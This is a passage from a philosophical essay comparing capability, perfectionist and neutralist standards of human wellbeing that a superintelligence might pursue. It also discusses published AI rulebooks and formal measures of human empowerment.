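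OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a different design, in which about 1,000 participants in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each prompt. A reasoning model ranked the same responses by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals for the Spec, deferred some and rejected others, but did not check the final proposals with the participants. Participants also judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another, so their answers reveal little about the kind of trade-off between health and political control described above.

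Later consultations have been much larger. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that in December 2025 an AI interviewer talked to nearly 81,000 Claude users from 159 countries, in 70 languages, about their hopes and fears. According to its *Societal Impacts* page, Anthropic uses such research to change how Claude behaves. But the interviewees talked to the AI and not to one another, so nobody had to answer anyone else's objections, and answering objections is most of what Sen means by public reasoning.

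The companies have also kept the final decision. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) presents the current document as the company's own vision of Claude's values. OpenAI has changed the Model Spec many times in response to public feedback, but a group of its own staff approves each update. Parekh (2026) noted in the newsletter *AI* that OpenAI released another update in late October 2026.

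This may be acceptable for a chatbot, since users who dislike its rules can switch to another, but people could not switch away from a superintelligence that controlled their living conditions. For its standard to rest on public reasoning in Sen's sense, they would need the power to adopt the standard and change it later, even when the system thought they were wrong.

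## Perfectionism: a duty to promote good lives

Neither Sen nor Nussbaum gives a superintelligence much reason to care what people do with their opportunities. Suppose the system in the earlier example reforms, and the idle residents gain all ten central capabilities. They could now govern their towns, study physics or start an orchestra. Nearly all of them watch videos instead, though they know what else they could do. Under Nussbaum's theory, this is not an injustice. A perfectionist would say that their lives are going badly and that an agent able to help should do so.

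Perfectionists believe that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them, and that those with power should promote lives that contain them. They have mostly had governments in mind, and some of the standard arguments change a lot when applied to a superintelligence instead.

### What makes a life good

One tradition, which goes back to Aristotle, identifies a good life with the development of human nature. Thomas Hurka defends a modern version, in which people live well by developing capacities essential to being human, such as rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), by Steven Wall, describes a demanding morality in which everyone shares the goal of the greatest development of all human beings at all times, and nobody may give their own development more weight than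 a stranger's. No level of development counts as enough, so someone with extraordinary gifts who reaches a merely decent level has fallen short. A superintelligence that could give people another century of healthy life would have a reason to do so if they could use the time to develop further.

Other perfectionists list good things, such as friendship, knowledge and the experience of art, without appealing to human nature. They then have to explain why these things belong on the list and others don't. Hurka can explain this by appealing to human nature, but he must find properties that are central to it and always good to develop. Nussbaum avoids Hurka's difficulty because she doesn't derive her list from human nature.

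Neither version implies that everyone should live the same way. People have different talents, so one person may develop best through music and another through athletics. It may also be impossible to rank friendship against understanding, in which case a sociable life and a scholarly one could both be excellent.

Perfectionists disagree about whether greater achievements should count for more. Suppose we could measure people's development on a scale. One person is at 9, another is at 99, and a superintelligence can raise only one of them by a point. If every point counts equally, they have equal claims to help. If the value of a life is the square of its development, the first person's gain is worth 10² − 9² = 19 and the second's is worth 100² − 99² = 199, so the help goes to the person who already has far more. A system with vast means would rarely have to ration teaching or equipment, but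 it might still have to ration things that only other people can give, such as an audience's attention.

### Raz on autonomy and worthless options

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz combined perfectionism with liberalism, which many had thought impossible. As Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, liberals had usually wanted the state to stay neutral about how people live, while perfectionists think it has a duty to promote people's good. Raz reconciled the two views by making autonomy, the power to direct one's own life, central to that good. Autonomy requires an adequate range of worthwhile options, and Raz thought there were many such options because many incompatible ways of life are good.

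But Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. He wrote that "protecting bad options does not enable one to enjoy valuable autonomy". A government that closes off a worthless option, or makes it more expensive, may therefore remove nothing of value. Raz also argued that governments need to support good options, because strict neutrality would threaten the survival of many cherished parts of a culture. For example, a resident who wants to play the oboe in an orchestra can't supply the other players, the teachers and the hall alone.

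Raz, though, thought coercion was justified only to prevent harm, including harm to oneself. *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* says he would let the law discourage victimless wrongs by non-coercive means, but not make them crimes. Without coercion, a government might still subsidise concerts, build running paths or create options that nobody had before. Most perfectionists accept some coercion, but Hurka calls it a clumsy way to promote good lives.

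Non-coercive promotion usually involves some indirect coercion, because someone has to pay for it. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* concedes that moderate perfectionist measures use tax money, and defends this by appeal to citizens' welfare. A superintelligence that could build a concert hall at almost no cost to anyone wouldn't need that defence. It could also make the good options extremely attractive, which raises a different worry.

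The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that changing people's incentives can be manipulative even when nobody forces them to do anything. George Sher answered that every government shapes preferences and incentives, whether it means to or not, so doing it on purpose need not reduce autonomy any further. Sher's reply seems even stronger for a superintelligence that largely determines living conditions, because even if it declines to promote good lives, people still choose among options it has arranged or allowed. However, people can resist unplanned influences, which often pull in different directions, more easily than an environment that one very capable agent has adjusted towards a single result.

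### When the usual faults are missing

Some critics accept that some lives are better than others but deny that governments can do much to promote the better ones. Officials may hold false beliefs about the good or favour the pastimes of their own class, and they have to write one rule for millions of people. If such failures were common enough, perfectionists would have reason to want a neutral state, because it would promote good lives better. Perfectionists reply that this argument proves too much, since officials that incompetent could not be trusted to administer justice either.

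A superintelligence might have none of these faults. It could know that one resident would flourish as a carpenter and another as a monk, and suggest each possibility at the right moment. It would not need to please voters. The most practical argument for leaving people alone, that interference usually backfires, would therefore be much weaker. Anyone who has relied on that argument would have to say whether they object to all interference or only to bad interference.

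A system with a mistaken idea of the good life, however, would pursue it just as effectively as a correct one, and the people it was trying to improve might have no way to tell. Some goods are also hard for anyone to promote. A system can introduce two people who would like each other, but only they can form the friendship. Kant concluded from facts of this kind that nobody can have a duty to perfect someone else. Wall thinks this overstates a sound point, because others can still provide the conditions in which people develop themselves.

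### Whether people must endorse their own lives

Ronald Dworkin and Will Kymlicka argued that imposing a good life on someone defeats its own purpose. In Kymlicka's words, "No life goes better by being led from the outside" according to values the person rejects. Religious worship is the most persuasive example, since a person who performs the rituals without belief seems to gain nothing from them.

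*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček 2021) examines Hurka's reply, which separates the strong claim that an activity has no value for a person who does not endorse it from the weak claim that endorsement adds value. Kafka thought poorly of much of his own work, and it would be absurd to conclude, as the strong claim implies, that writing it was worthless for him. To illustrate the weak claim, suppose an afternoon of choral singing is worth 10 to someone who sees no point in it and 15 to someone who does, while an afternoon of videos is worth 3 to someone who endorses it. A reluctant singer would still gain 7 by choosing the choir over the videos. The self-defeat argument depends on the strong claim, which would reduce the value of the reluctant singer's afternoon from 10 to zero.

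Hurka adds that a government can forbid something worthless without making anyone do anything in particular. Dworkin's answer was that a good life is a skilful response to the challenge of one's circumstances, and that others cannot improve that challenge by narrowing and simplifying it in advance. This is plausible for some parts of life, such as choosing a vocation, but it is less plausible that people live better for having had to resist every available addiction.

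Dworkin and Kymlicka were thinking of governments that override people's values, but a superintelligence might be able to change those values. If it made the reluctant singer love singing, she would receive the full 15 under either claim, and the endorsement requirement would not have protected her. The requirement must therefore also cover how she came to endorse the activity. Sládeček allows a state to influence what people endorse as long as it avoids manipulation and deceit. The person should be able to say that she changed her mind because of new evidence. But a system might pass this test and still steer her values by choosing which true facts to show her, and when.

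Endorsement therefore gives a superintelligence a strong reason to persuade people openly and let them refuse, but it doesn't show that the system should have no view about how they live.

### Self-direction as one of the goods

A perfectionist can reach a similar conclusion without Dworkin's argument. Hurka (2021), in *Perfectionism*, observes that whether perfectionism favours liberty depends on what it counts as good, and that it does if self-direction is one of those goods. John Stuart Mill did this in the nineteenth century when he treated "individuality" as an essential part of a good life.

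The philosopher John Tasioulas applies a related idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He thinks well-being consists largely in successful engagement with worthwhile pursuits, including achievement, understanding, friendship and play. He objects to equating it with pleasure or satisfied preferences, because a government could produce both by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. On this view, an income paid to people who have lost their jobs to machines would not replace the engagement they had found in work. He would rather AI made work more challenging and less dangerous than abolished it.

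Tasioulas also gives a reason for people to make decisions that a machine could make well. Values often conflict in ways that leave several options, none worse than the others. Teaching may suit someone better than surgery without being the single best career for that person. People develop and express their own character by choosing among such options, and they cannot do this if a machine chooses for them. Even when a decision has one correct answer, it may matter who makes it. A patient with cancer mainly wants an accurate diagnosis, but when a machine sentences a defendant, even correctly, the defendant loses the judgement of a fellow citizen who is answerable for it.

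These arguments restrict what a perfectionist superintelligence should do, but they make self-direction one good among several that the others can outweigh. Wall gives the example of a ban on dangerous drugs that would stop many people from ruining their lives while limiting the individuality of only a few. Mill's opposition to such bans depends on individuality having priority over everything else in a good life, and it is not obvious why it should. With an ordinary government, doubts about whether the ban would work are often reason enough not to impose it. A superintelligence could remove many of those doubts, and the value of self-direction would then have to outweigh nearly certain benefits.

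The comparison can also mislead if the system makes it one decision at a time. The system might correct Irena, the literate woman with the AI assistant, whenever it foresees a mistake, steering her away from a bad investment, then an unsuitable husband, then a dull career. Each correction might do more good than harm, but after a thousand of them Irena would have an excellent life that was mostly the system's work. A perfectionist who values self-direction should therefore object to the thousand corrections together, even if no single one was wrong.

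Some liberals want firmer protection for autonomy than this. Joel Feinberg treated it as a sovereign right, which others may not infringe even for the person's own overall good. That would settle Irena's case immediately, but the limit it puts on promoting good lives comes from outside perfectionism.

### Respect for people who disagree

Nussbaum's objection to perfectionism would apply even if the imposed ideal were correct. In *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011), she defines perfectionist liberalism as a view that bases political principles on controversial doctrines about value and the good life. Her main example is Raz. She points out that he bases toleration on the ideal of autonomy and on the truth of pluralism, the doctrine that many incompatible ways of life are good. Someone who believes there is one true path to salvation cannot accept that doctrine. A state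 founded on it would let the believer worship freely but would officially hold that the belief is false.

Nussbaum insists that respect is owed to persons, not to their doctrines. But she thinks people's search for the meaning of life is so bound up with their doctrines that a government demeans the person when it denigrates the doctrine. A government should also respect citizens whose beliefs are not rational. Many people believe in astrology, and some Christians regard the Trinity as a mystery meant to humble human reason. Such people can still be reasonable in the sense that matters for politics, if they are willing to offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them.

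Perfectionists have a different idea of respect. Wall (2014), in *Perfectionism, Reasonableness, and Respect*, rejects the claim that perfectionist liberals cannot give an appealing account of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sketches an account in which people can revise their ideas about the good, so a state respects them by giving valid reasons for what it supports and leaving them able to consider those reasons. Nussbaum's argument is also weakest for commitments that are not part of anyone's identity. For example, a council does not insult residents who would rather watch television when it builds a swimming pool.

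Replacing the state with a superintelligence makes the perfectionist reply harder to defend. Giving people reasons respects their rational powers only if they can assess the reasons, and some of the system's might be far beyond them, so they would have to take its word. People can also easily dismiss an official's low opinion of their way of life, because officials are often wrong. If an agent with a deserved reputation for being right announced that a community's religion made its members' lives worse, those members would find it much harder to keep what Rawls called a secure conviction that their plan of life is worth carrying out. The system's competence, which weakened the practical objection to perfectionism, therefore strengthens the objection about respect. This is a good reason for a superintelligence not to rank people's deepest commitments in its public policy, though it could still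 provide a swimming pool or answer honestly when someone asks.

Wall has proposed that if reason cannot rank two ideals and both have followers in a society, the state should support them even-handedly. A superintelligence following this principle would treat the carpenter and the monk alike. It could still favour both lives over the residents' endless videos, provided its judgement about the videos was correct.

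### Perfectionist proposals for AI

Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI developers to aim for flourishing as well as safety. *Positive Alignment* argues that existing work mostly defines what a model must not do. A model can obey every prohibition and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. The paper describes four families of theory about the good life, based on pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of objective goods, and the excellent use of human capacities. It does not choose among them, arguing that they support one another because virtues help people achieve their goals, which brings satisfaction and happiness.

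The paper's main safeguard against paternalism is a distinction between "consented guidance", in which a user authorises the system to help align their daily actions with their own deeper goals, and "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines those goals. People who want a system that simply follows instructions may have one. To guard against dependence, the paper would also measure whether a system helps people complete a task while building the skills to do it without help.

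The remaining safeguards are institutional. Communities would write their own norms as modules for a shared model, and members could leave or start a rival version. A parent might, for instance, buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. On this view, a central authority can manage some of the work of making AI safe, but any central attempt to define the good life becomes paternalistic or authoritarian.

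Consented guidance would work under a superintelligence much as it does with a chatbot. A resident who was tired of watching videos could ask the system to nag her to practice the oboe. But the system could do little to guide residents who never ask. The institutional safeguards would fail, because they depend on people having alternatives. By the paper's argument, a superintelligence should not define flourishing for everyone, though it might help many communities pursue their own definitions. The paper leaves open when, if ever, an AI may put people's long-term flourishing ahead of what they say they want.

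Two other proposals start from a more definite account of human nature and give AI a smaller role. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas (2024) hold that people flourish by freely exercising their capacities for reason, communication and social life, and that a political community exists to make this possible for every member. They want AI systems to be "intelligent tools" for this purpose. They also defend a qualified right to a human decision, which would bar AI from making certain decisions and let people opt out of others or appeal against them. They doubt that a being without a human nature could be properly attuned to human morality. If they are right, a superintelligence would be unfit to judge how people should live.

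The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), reaches a similar position from Catholic teaching. It describes human intelligence as embodied, social and directed towards truth and ultimately God, and it holds that people have worth because God created them in his image, whatever their skill or success. AI should be a tool that complements human intelligence, and people should remain responsible for its use. The note warns that looking to AI for the meaning and fulfilment people should seek in God would be idolatry. By this standard, a superintelligence would be wrong to take over running people's lives, even if it steered them towards the goods the Church recommends.

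### Whether Nussbaum's list is perfectionist too

Nussbaum's critics have applied her objection to her own approach. Séverine Deneulin argued in 2002 that the capabilities approach cannot guide policy without a perfectionist view of the human good. Linda Barclay argued in 2003 that Nussbaum is really a comprehensive liberal, meaning that her political principles rest on a general view about how to live. Her list does seem to be a list of good things, and practical reason, which organises the other items, resembles the autonomy that Raz put at the centre of a good life.

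Nussbaum answers that the list belongs to a limited political doctrine, which people can accept for different reasons. The list also requires only that people have certain opportunities, and it does not rank the lives they make with them. Someone who joins a strict religious order and obeys its superior in everything has used practical reason to choose a life in which they will seldom use it. Raz would have to ask whether such a life still contains enough autonomy to be good, whereas Nussbaum asks only whether the person was able to choose it and can still leave.

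This is a real difference, but it does not remove every judgement about the good. Terlazzo (2014), in *The perfectionism of Nussbaum's adaptive preferences*, finds the perfectionism in how Nussbaum treats preferences that people form by adjusting to a lack of options. If a woman who has never been allowed to study says that she doesn't want to, Nussbaum does not take this as evidence that she has no claim to an education. Setting her view aside requires believing that the opportunity matters whether or not she values it.

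The list therefore seems to rest on a thin perfectionism about opportunities. A superintelligence that adopted the list would have to make sure that the residents could start an orchestra and that their children learned enough about music to know whether they wanted one, but it would not have to get anyone to take part.

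## Neutralism: resources, rights and people's own preferences

A neutralist would object even to guaranteeing the orchestra and the music lessons, because someone must first decide that music deserves a guarantee. On this view, a superintelligence should secure a fair share of resources and equal liberties for everyone, then let people live as they choose, whether or not they live well.

Rawls gives a strong reason for neutrality in *Political Liberalism* (1993). People who think freely and in good faith go on disagreeing about religion and the good life, so a government could keep a whole society attached to one doctrine only by oppression. Governments that have tried needed censors and informers, who cost a lot and provoked resistance. A superintelligence might achieve the same conformity by adjusting what children read and whom they happen to meet, perhaps without anyone noticing. People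 also couldn't emigrate or vote it out. Restraint therefore matters more the more easily an agent could convert everyone to its own idea of the good.

Rawls accepted that no set of institutions affects all ways of life equally, and he asked governments to be neutral in their aims, not in their effects. That standard is easier to defend for an official who can't foresee much than for a superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligence has two equally cheap and healthy plans for a city and knows that one will leave the monasteries empty within two generations. It could hardly excuse choosing that plan by saying that it didn't aim to discourage monastic life. The philosopher Alan Patten has proposed a stricter test, under which a state is neutral if its policies accommodate rival ways of life equally. This test suits an agent with foresight better, though the agent would have to pay close attention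 to how each way of life was faring.

### Fair shares of what?

Rawls proposed that people are owed fair shares of primary goods, such as liberties, income and wealth, because citizens need them whatever else they want from life. His later list also names free movement and free choice of occupation. Under his principles, everyone has the same liberties, and inequalities of income and wealth are fair only if they come with positions open to all and benefit the worst off as much as possible. In return, people take responsibility for their own ends, so someone who is miserable without fine wine has no claim to more money than someone who is happy with beer. Primary goods are also fairly easy to check. It would be much easier for people to find out whether a superintelligence had given them their legal rights and income than whether it had given them good lives.

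Ronald Dworkin proposed equality of resources in 1981 and explained it with a story about shipwrecked people on an empty island. Each person gets the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for the island's land, animals and trees until nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle to their own, a condition Dworkin called the envy test. The prices make each person's choices reflect what other people give up as a result, and nobody has to judge whether growing wheat is a better life than watching birds.

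The auction cannot share out health or talent, so Dworkin added a hypothetical insurance market. He asked how much cover against disability people would buy if they had equal resources and equal risks, and he set compensation at that level. Suppose 100 islanders have 100 units each, and each has a 5% chance of losing the use of their legs. A wheelchair, ramps and an adapted house cost 90. Full cover would cost each person 4.5, but the average islander would buy only 60 of cover, for a premium of 3, and keep the difference for other things. The premiums raise 300, which pays 60 to each of the five people who become disabled. Each of them then has 100 − 3 + 60 = 157. After paying for full mobility, they have 67 left, while their neighbours have 97.

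A third kind of neutralist would have the system satisfy people's preferences, whatever they are. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that the only final test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants. He meant the wants a person would have with full information and careful reasoning, and he excluded hostile wants, such as those arising from sadism or envy. Rawls and Dworkin both rejected preference satisfaction as the measure, partly because using it would give more to people with expensive tastes.

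### Why free concert tickets might be an insult

Neutralists also have to explain what is wrong with subsidised concerts, which nobody has to attend. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that such measures are usually paternalistic. By his definition, an agent treats someone paternalistically when it tries to improve that person's life because it doubts that they would manage well on their own, even with the relevant information. Suppose the residents already have fair shares and could pay for concerts if they wanted to. If the system gives them tickets when it could have given them money, it probably expects them to waste the money. Quong thinks this wrongs them, because it treats free and equal citizens as though they couldn't form, revise and pursue their own ideas of the good.

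Some subsidies escape this charge. A system that finds fellow players for the would-be oboist need not think any of them foolish.

Quong was writing about governments, whose low opinion of their citizens' judgement is often mistaken, whereas a superintelligence's would often be correct. But his argument doesn't depend on that opinion being false. People have the status of free and equal citizens because they can run their own lives well enough, even if something else could run them better. It is less clear why an agent that isn't a fellow citizen must respect that status, though people living under such an agent would have the same reasons to want it to. Quong's definition would still let the system help in many ways. It could tell residents what concerts are on, what regular players say about them, and how many people give up the oboe in the first year, because this information would help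 them use their own judgement.

### The wheelchair and Pogge's reply

Sen objects that the same share of primary goods does less for some people than for others, and his objection applies to equal resources in general. A wheelchair user with the same income as everyone else must spend part of it just to get around. Nussbaum adds in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that more money may not fix this. Even a rich wheelchair user can't enter a courthouse that has only stairs unless the building is changed.

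Rawls replied that his theory starts with citizens whose abilities fall within a normal range, and that legislatures can provide for illness and accidents once they know how common and costly these are. Dworkin's insurance scheme deals with disability from the start. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) he challenged Sen to say what equal capabilities would add. He argued that the goal is equal welfare if capabilities include an equal ability to be happy and respect oneself, and equal resources if they don't. But the island example shows one difference between equal resources and equal capabilities. Its disabled residents have received everything Dworkin's scheme gives them, and they still have to choose between full mobility and things their neighbours can afford.

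The philosopher Thomas Pogge defended resources more fully in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* (2002). He points out that streets, stairs and buses are resources too. A society that designs them for people who walk has given wheelchair users less than a fair share of what everyone paid for, and a resource theorist can condemn this without mentioning capabilities. Resource theorists can likewise condemn many of the social obstacles that the capabilities approach emphasises. For example, Dara's inability to speak before the council plainly violates equal political liberty, which comes first among Rawls's principles.

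Some natural differences remain even when institutions are fair. Pogge argues that to give people extra resources for these, a capabilities theorist has to rank some people's natural endowments as worse than others', which is demeaning, while a resource theorist can regard people as simply different, as they are in hair colour. This argument is much weaker than the first part of his reply. Elizabeth Anderson has answered that someone who asks for a ramp is asking for what she needs to take part as an equal, and nobody has to rate her as a person to build it. A superintelligence could likewise supply wheelchairs and hearing aids without giving every human being an overall score. It might be tempted to calculate such scores, and Pogge is right that this would be insulting.

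### When people want too little

The second objection is about adaptive preferences, like that of the woman who has never been allowed to study and says she doesn't want to. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In it, 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so they had probably learned to expect so little that they didn't count their condition as bad health. Nussbaum describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but didn't complain until they learned from a government programme that their situation could be different.

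This objection has little force against Rawls or Dworkin, because they would give the widows a fair share however contented they were. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to satisfy preferences. Harsanyi could ignore what the widows said and ask what they would want if they were fully informed. But a woman who has never gone to school can't become fully informed about education just by hearing facts. She would have to be educated, which would change her in other ways, and it isn't obvious why what she would want then should settle what is good for her now.

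Adaptation is not always a defect. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), which did much to define the subject, the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour from a person who deliberately reshapes her desires to fit her life. A forty-year-old who gives up hope of becoming a dancer and takes up gardening has adapted sensibly, and a system that dismissed her love of gardening as a symptom would be intolerably patronizing.

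Neutralists can suggest a test that doesn't depend on any list of good things. The system would make the missing option available, safe and affordable, and see whether people still prefer to go without it. If a woman can study and still doesn't want to, the system should leave her alone. The test is sensible, but it involves giving people a capability in order to find out what they want.

The worry that a superintelligence might alter people's minds to meet a standard is most serious when the standard is preference satisfaction. Suppose a resident has ten strong desires and the system has satisfied six. It can raise her score from 60% to 100% by satisfying the other four or by getting rid of them, and getting rid of them may be easier. A neutralist could forbid this by counting only the desires she would have had without the system's influence. But if the system largely determines how people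 live, there may be no such desires to count. Preference satisfaction is therefore the least suitable of the three standards for a superintelligence, although it defers most to what people want.

### Whether a list of capabilities can be neutral

In *From Primary Goods to Capabilities* (2008), the historian Eric Nelson argued that a theory of justice cannot replace primary goods with capabilities and stay neutral. People can use primary goods such as money and liberties for many purposes of their own choosing. A capability is an ability to do or be a particular thing, so putting it on a list of what everybody is owed requires someone to judge that thing worth being able to do or be. People with different ideas of the good will disagree about that.

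Primary goods are not perfectly neutral either. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that they help some lives much more than others. Money and freedom of choice are extremely useful to an aspiring entrepreneur, but much less useful to someone whose idea of a good life depends on a close community with shared traditions. Nelson's contrast is therefore one of degree, but it still matters, because people can put income towards a pilgrimage or a motorcycle but cannot exchange Nussbaum's guarantee of contact with other species for either.

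Nussbaum answers that people can accept the list for different reasons. She relies on Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, which requires political principles that don't rest on any one religion or philosophy. A Catholic may support religious liberty because she believes God wants free worship, and an atheist because he thinks nobody should have power over other people's minds. Nussbaum argues that reasonable people could come to accept her list over time, not that everyone accepts it now.

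Even a hermit who has given up property, sex, politics and most company could accept the list of capabilities. His renunciation might mean less to him if he had never had anything to give up.

Education is a harder case. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from their faith and community. Nussbaum accepts compulsory education because children need it to develop capabilities they can use as adults. An Amish parent could reasonably object that preparing children to choose among many ways of life makes the Amish way much harder to pass on. But Rawls's theory faces a milder version of the same objection, because he too wants children to learn their rights, including the right to leave their religion.

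Nussbaum's list is less neutral than Rawls's primary goods on a few items. Nussbaum acknowledged in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that the item about other species had proved the most controversial. A person might reject it, or the item about play, without denying anyone's equality or liberty. People who believe that women should have no political voice also reject the list, but they reject Rawls's equal liberties too. Nelson is therefore right that the list is not strictly neutral. It departs from neutrality only slightly on the items that support citizenship, such as education and political participation, and more on the rest. A cautious superintelligence could firmly enforce the items that support citizenship and let communities argue about the others.

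### What abundance changes

Most of these disputes are about who should bear a cost. On Dworkin's island, people underinsured because a mobility package cost 90. If a superintelligence brought the price down to 0.9, full cover would cost each person 0.045, and hardly anyone would buy less. Dworkin's scheme would then pay for full mobility, as the capabilities approach requires. Expensive tastes would also stop burdening others, provided a machine could make the desired goods, such as wine. Both views would then have the superintelligence supply the wheelchair, repair the spinal injury if the person wanted that, and put a ramp on the courthouse.

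They would still disagree about anything the system could not manufacture. It could build a theatre for every playwright, but it could not give each one a large human audience without telling people how to spend their evenings. A resource theorist would look for fair rules for sharing scarce attention, perhaps an auction like the one on the island. A capabilities theorist would ask whether anyone was so isolated that they had lost the opportunity for affiliation, and would treat that loss as a reason to act even if the auction had been fair.

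The two views also differ about people who don't ask for help. Suppose Dara's neighbours drop the custom that kept her silent, and the system gives her an ample income and offers her a free reading teacher on request. She never asks for one because she grew up believing that reading isn't for women like her. The system has probably done enough by the standard of fair shares, but under the capabilities standard it should find out whether she could really take up the offer. It might introduce her to women who learned to read at her age, or hold the lessons somewhere she already goes. Even Quong need not object if the system acts because Dara lacks information or encouragement, not because it thinks she can't judge. If she then says no, both views require the system to accept her answer.

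Neutralism and the capabilities approach would still differ most over children. Adults can ask a generous system for whatever they like, but a child doesn't yet know what to ask for, and her upbringing will influence what she wants later. A neutralist would teach her enough to be a free citizen and to support herself, and the second aim loses much of its point when nobody needs to earn a living. Under Nussbaum's list, the system would also owe her the beginnings of imagination, friendship and play. After scarcity, the disagreement would be less about how much each person gets and more about what the system should offer people who haven't asked.

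### What AI developers have chosen

AI companies already face a small version of this problem when a user wants something unwise. In March 2026 OpenAI gave a neutralist reason for its Model Spec, arguing that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level. It therefore treats benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one for its models to pursue independently. Under this approach, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without first having to justify the business ethically.

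OpenAI's revision of 29 October 2026 moves somewhat closer to the capabilities approach. It organises the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A strictly neutral assistant would have no reason to strengthen an ability unless the user wanted that. The model should be objective by default on disputed questions. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one on a guess that they would like it.

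The revised text also limits what a model may do with its insight into people. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may say they might regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A system built on Harsanyi's informed preferences could easily make that mistake. Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity, which the company had classed as style guidance.

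Anthropic gives its models more of a view about how people's lives are going. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without being paternalistic. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but Claude should help differently if they have said they want to improve. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other sources too. This assumes that human connection is good for people, a mild form of perfectionism that few users would dispute.

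The two companies take similar positions on risks that affect only the person taking them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect a person's decision to do something legal but very dangerous, though Claude may express concern. Claude should treat controversial topics in a balanced way by default, but a business can switch this off for a purpose such as debate practice. Askell and colleagues include autonomy and individual wellbeing in a list, in no particular order, of values Claude must weigh. They say that how much latitude to give users is a difficult question.

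These are descriptions of intended behavior. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. Both documents are mainly about how a model should treat people who ask it for something. They offer much less guidance on how to treat someone like Dara, who has a free teacher and has never thought of asking for a lesson.

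## Turning capability into an objective an AI could pursue

An AI meant to help people like Dara before they ask needs a way to tell which changes would give them more real opportunities. Written guidelines leave this to the model's judgement. Some researchers have tried to define capability mathematically, so that a machine could calculate how much a person is able to do and choose actions that increase it. Sen's notation isn't enough for this, because it provides no way to compare two capability sets when neither contains the other.

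### Counting options

The simplest way to compare sets is to count the options in each. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms about freedom of choice has to do exactly that. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, explains the axioms, which in words are:

1. Two sets that contain one option each offer the same freedom, whatever the options are.
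2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing the same option from both, doesn't change how they rank.

The axioms imply that a person who may study physics or join an orchestra is as free as a person who may buy washing powder A or washing powder B. By the first axiom, physics alone offers as much freedom as powder A alone. By the third, the two remain equal when the orchestra is added to both, so physics and the orchestra offer as much freedom as powder A and the orchestra. The first axiom also makes the orchestra alone equal to powder B alone. Adding powder A to both shows that powder A and the orchestra offer as much freedom as the two powders. Similar steps work for any two sets of equal size, and the second axiom makes larger sets offer more freedom than smaller ones.

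Pattanaik and Xu called the counting rule naive. Foster traces the problem to the first of its three axioms. When he weakens the other two, the remaining rankings still depend only on the number of options, though some stop counting at a fixed number and one treats all sets as equal. The first axiom treats everyone with only one option as equally free, on the grounds that none of them has a choice. It therefore implies that someone whose only option is a career she loves is as free as someone whose only option is forced labour.

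Sen objected that a person's freedom depends on what their options are worth. One way to measure that worth is by the person's own preferences, but these can change when options are taken away. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) gives the example of Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer. A new government closes every medical school, and he comes to prefer farming. A ranking that counts only the options he now likes best shows no loss of freedom, because he can still farm. Some economists would therefore use the preferences that would be reasonable for Bob to have, but they disagree about which those are.

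Foster describes another method, which allows for all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One set of options offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option according to every one of those preferences. Jill, who can't decide between teaching and civil engineering, is freer with both careers open to her than with one. The method suits an AI that doesn't know what people will want, but it can't compare a set that contains only teaching with one that contains only engineering.

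### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, also start from what people might want, and they cite Sen's approach as their inspiration. They measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain, and how reliably. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which Dara can read. Their AI system models how the world works and how each person would behave when pursuing any given goal, but it neither knows nor guesses which goals people actually have.

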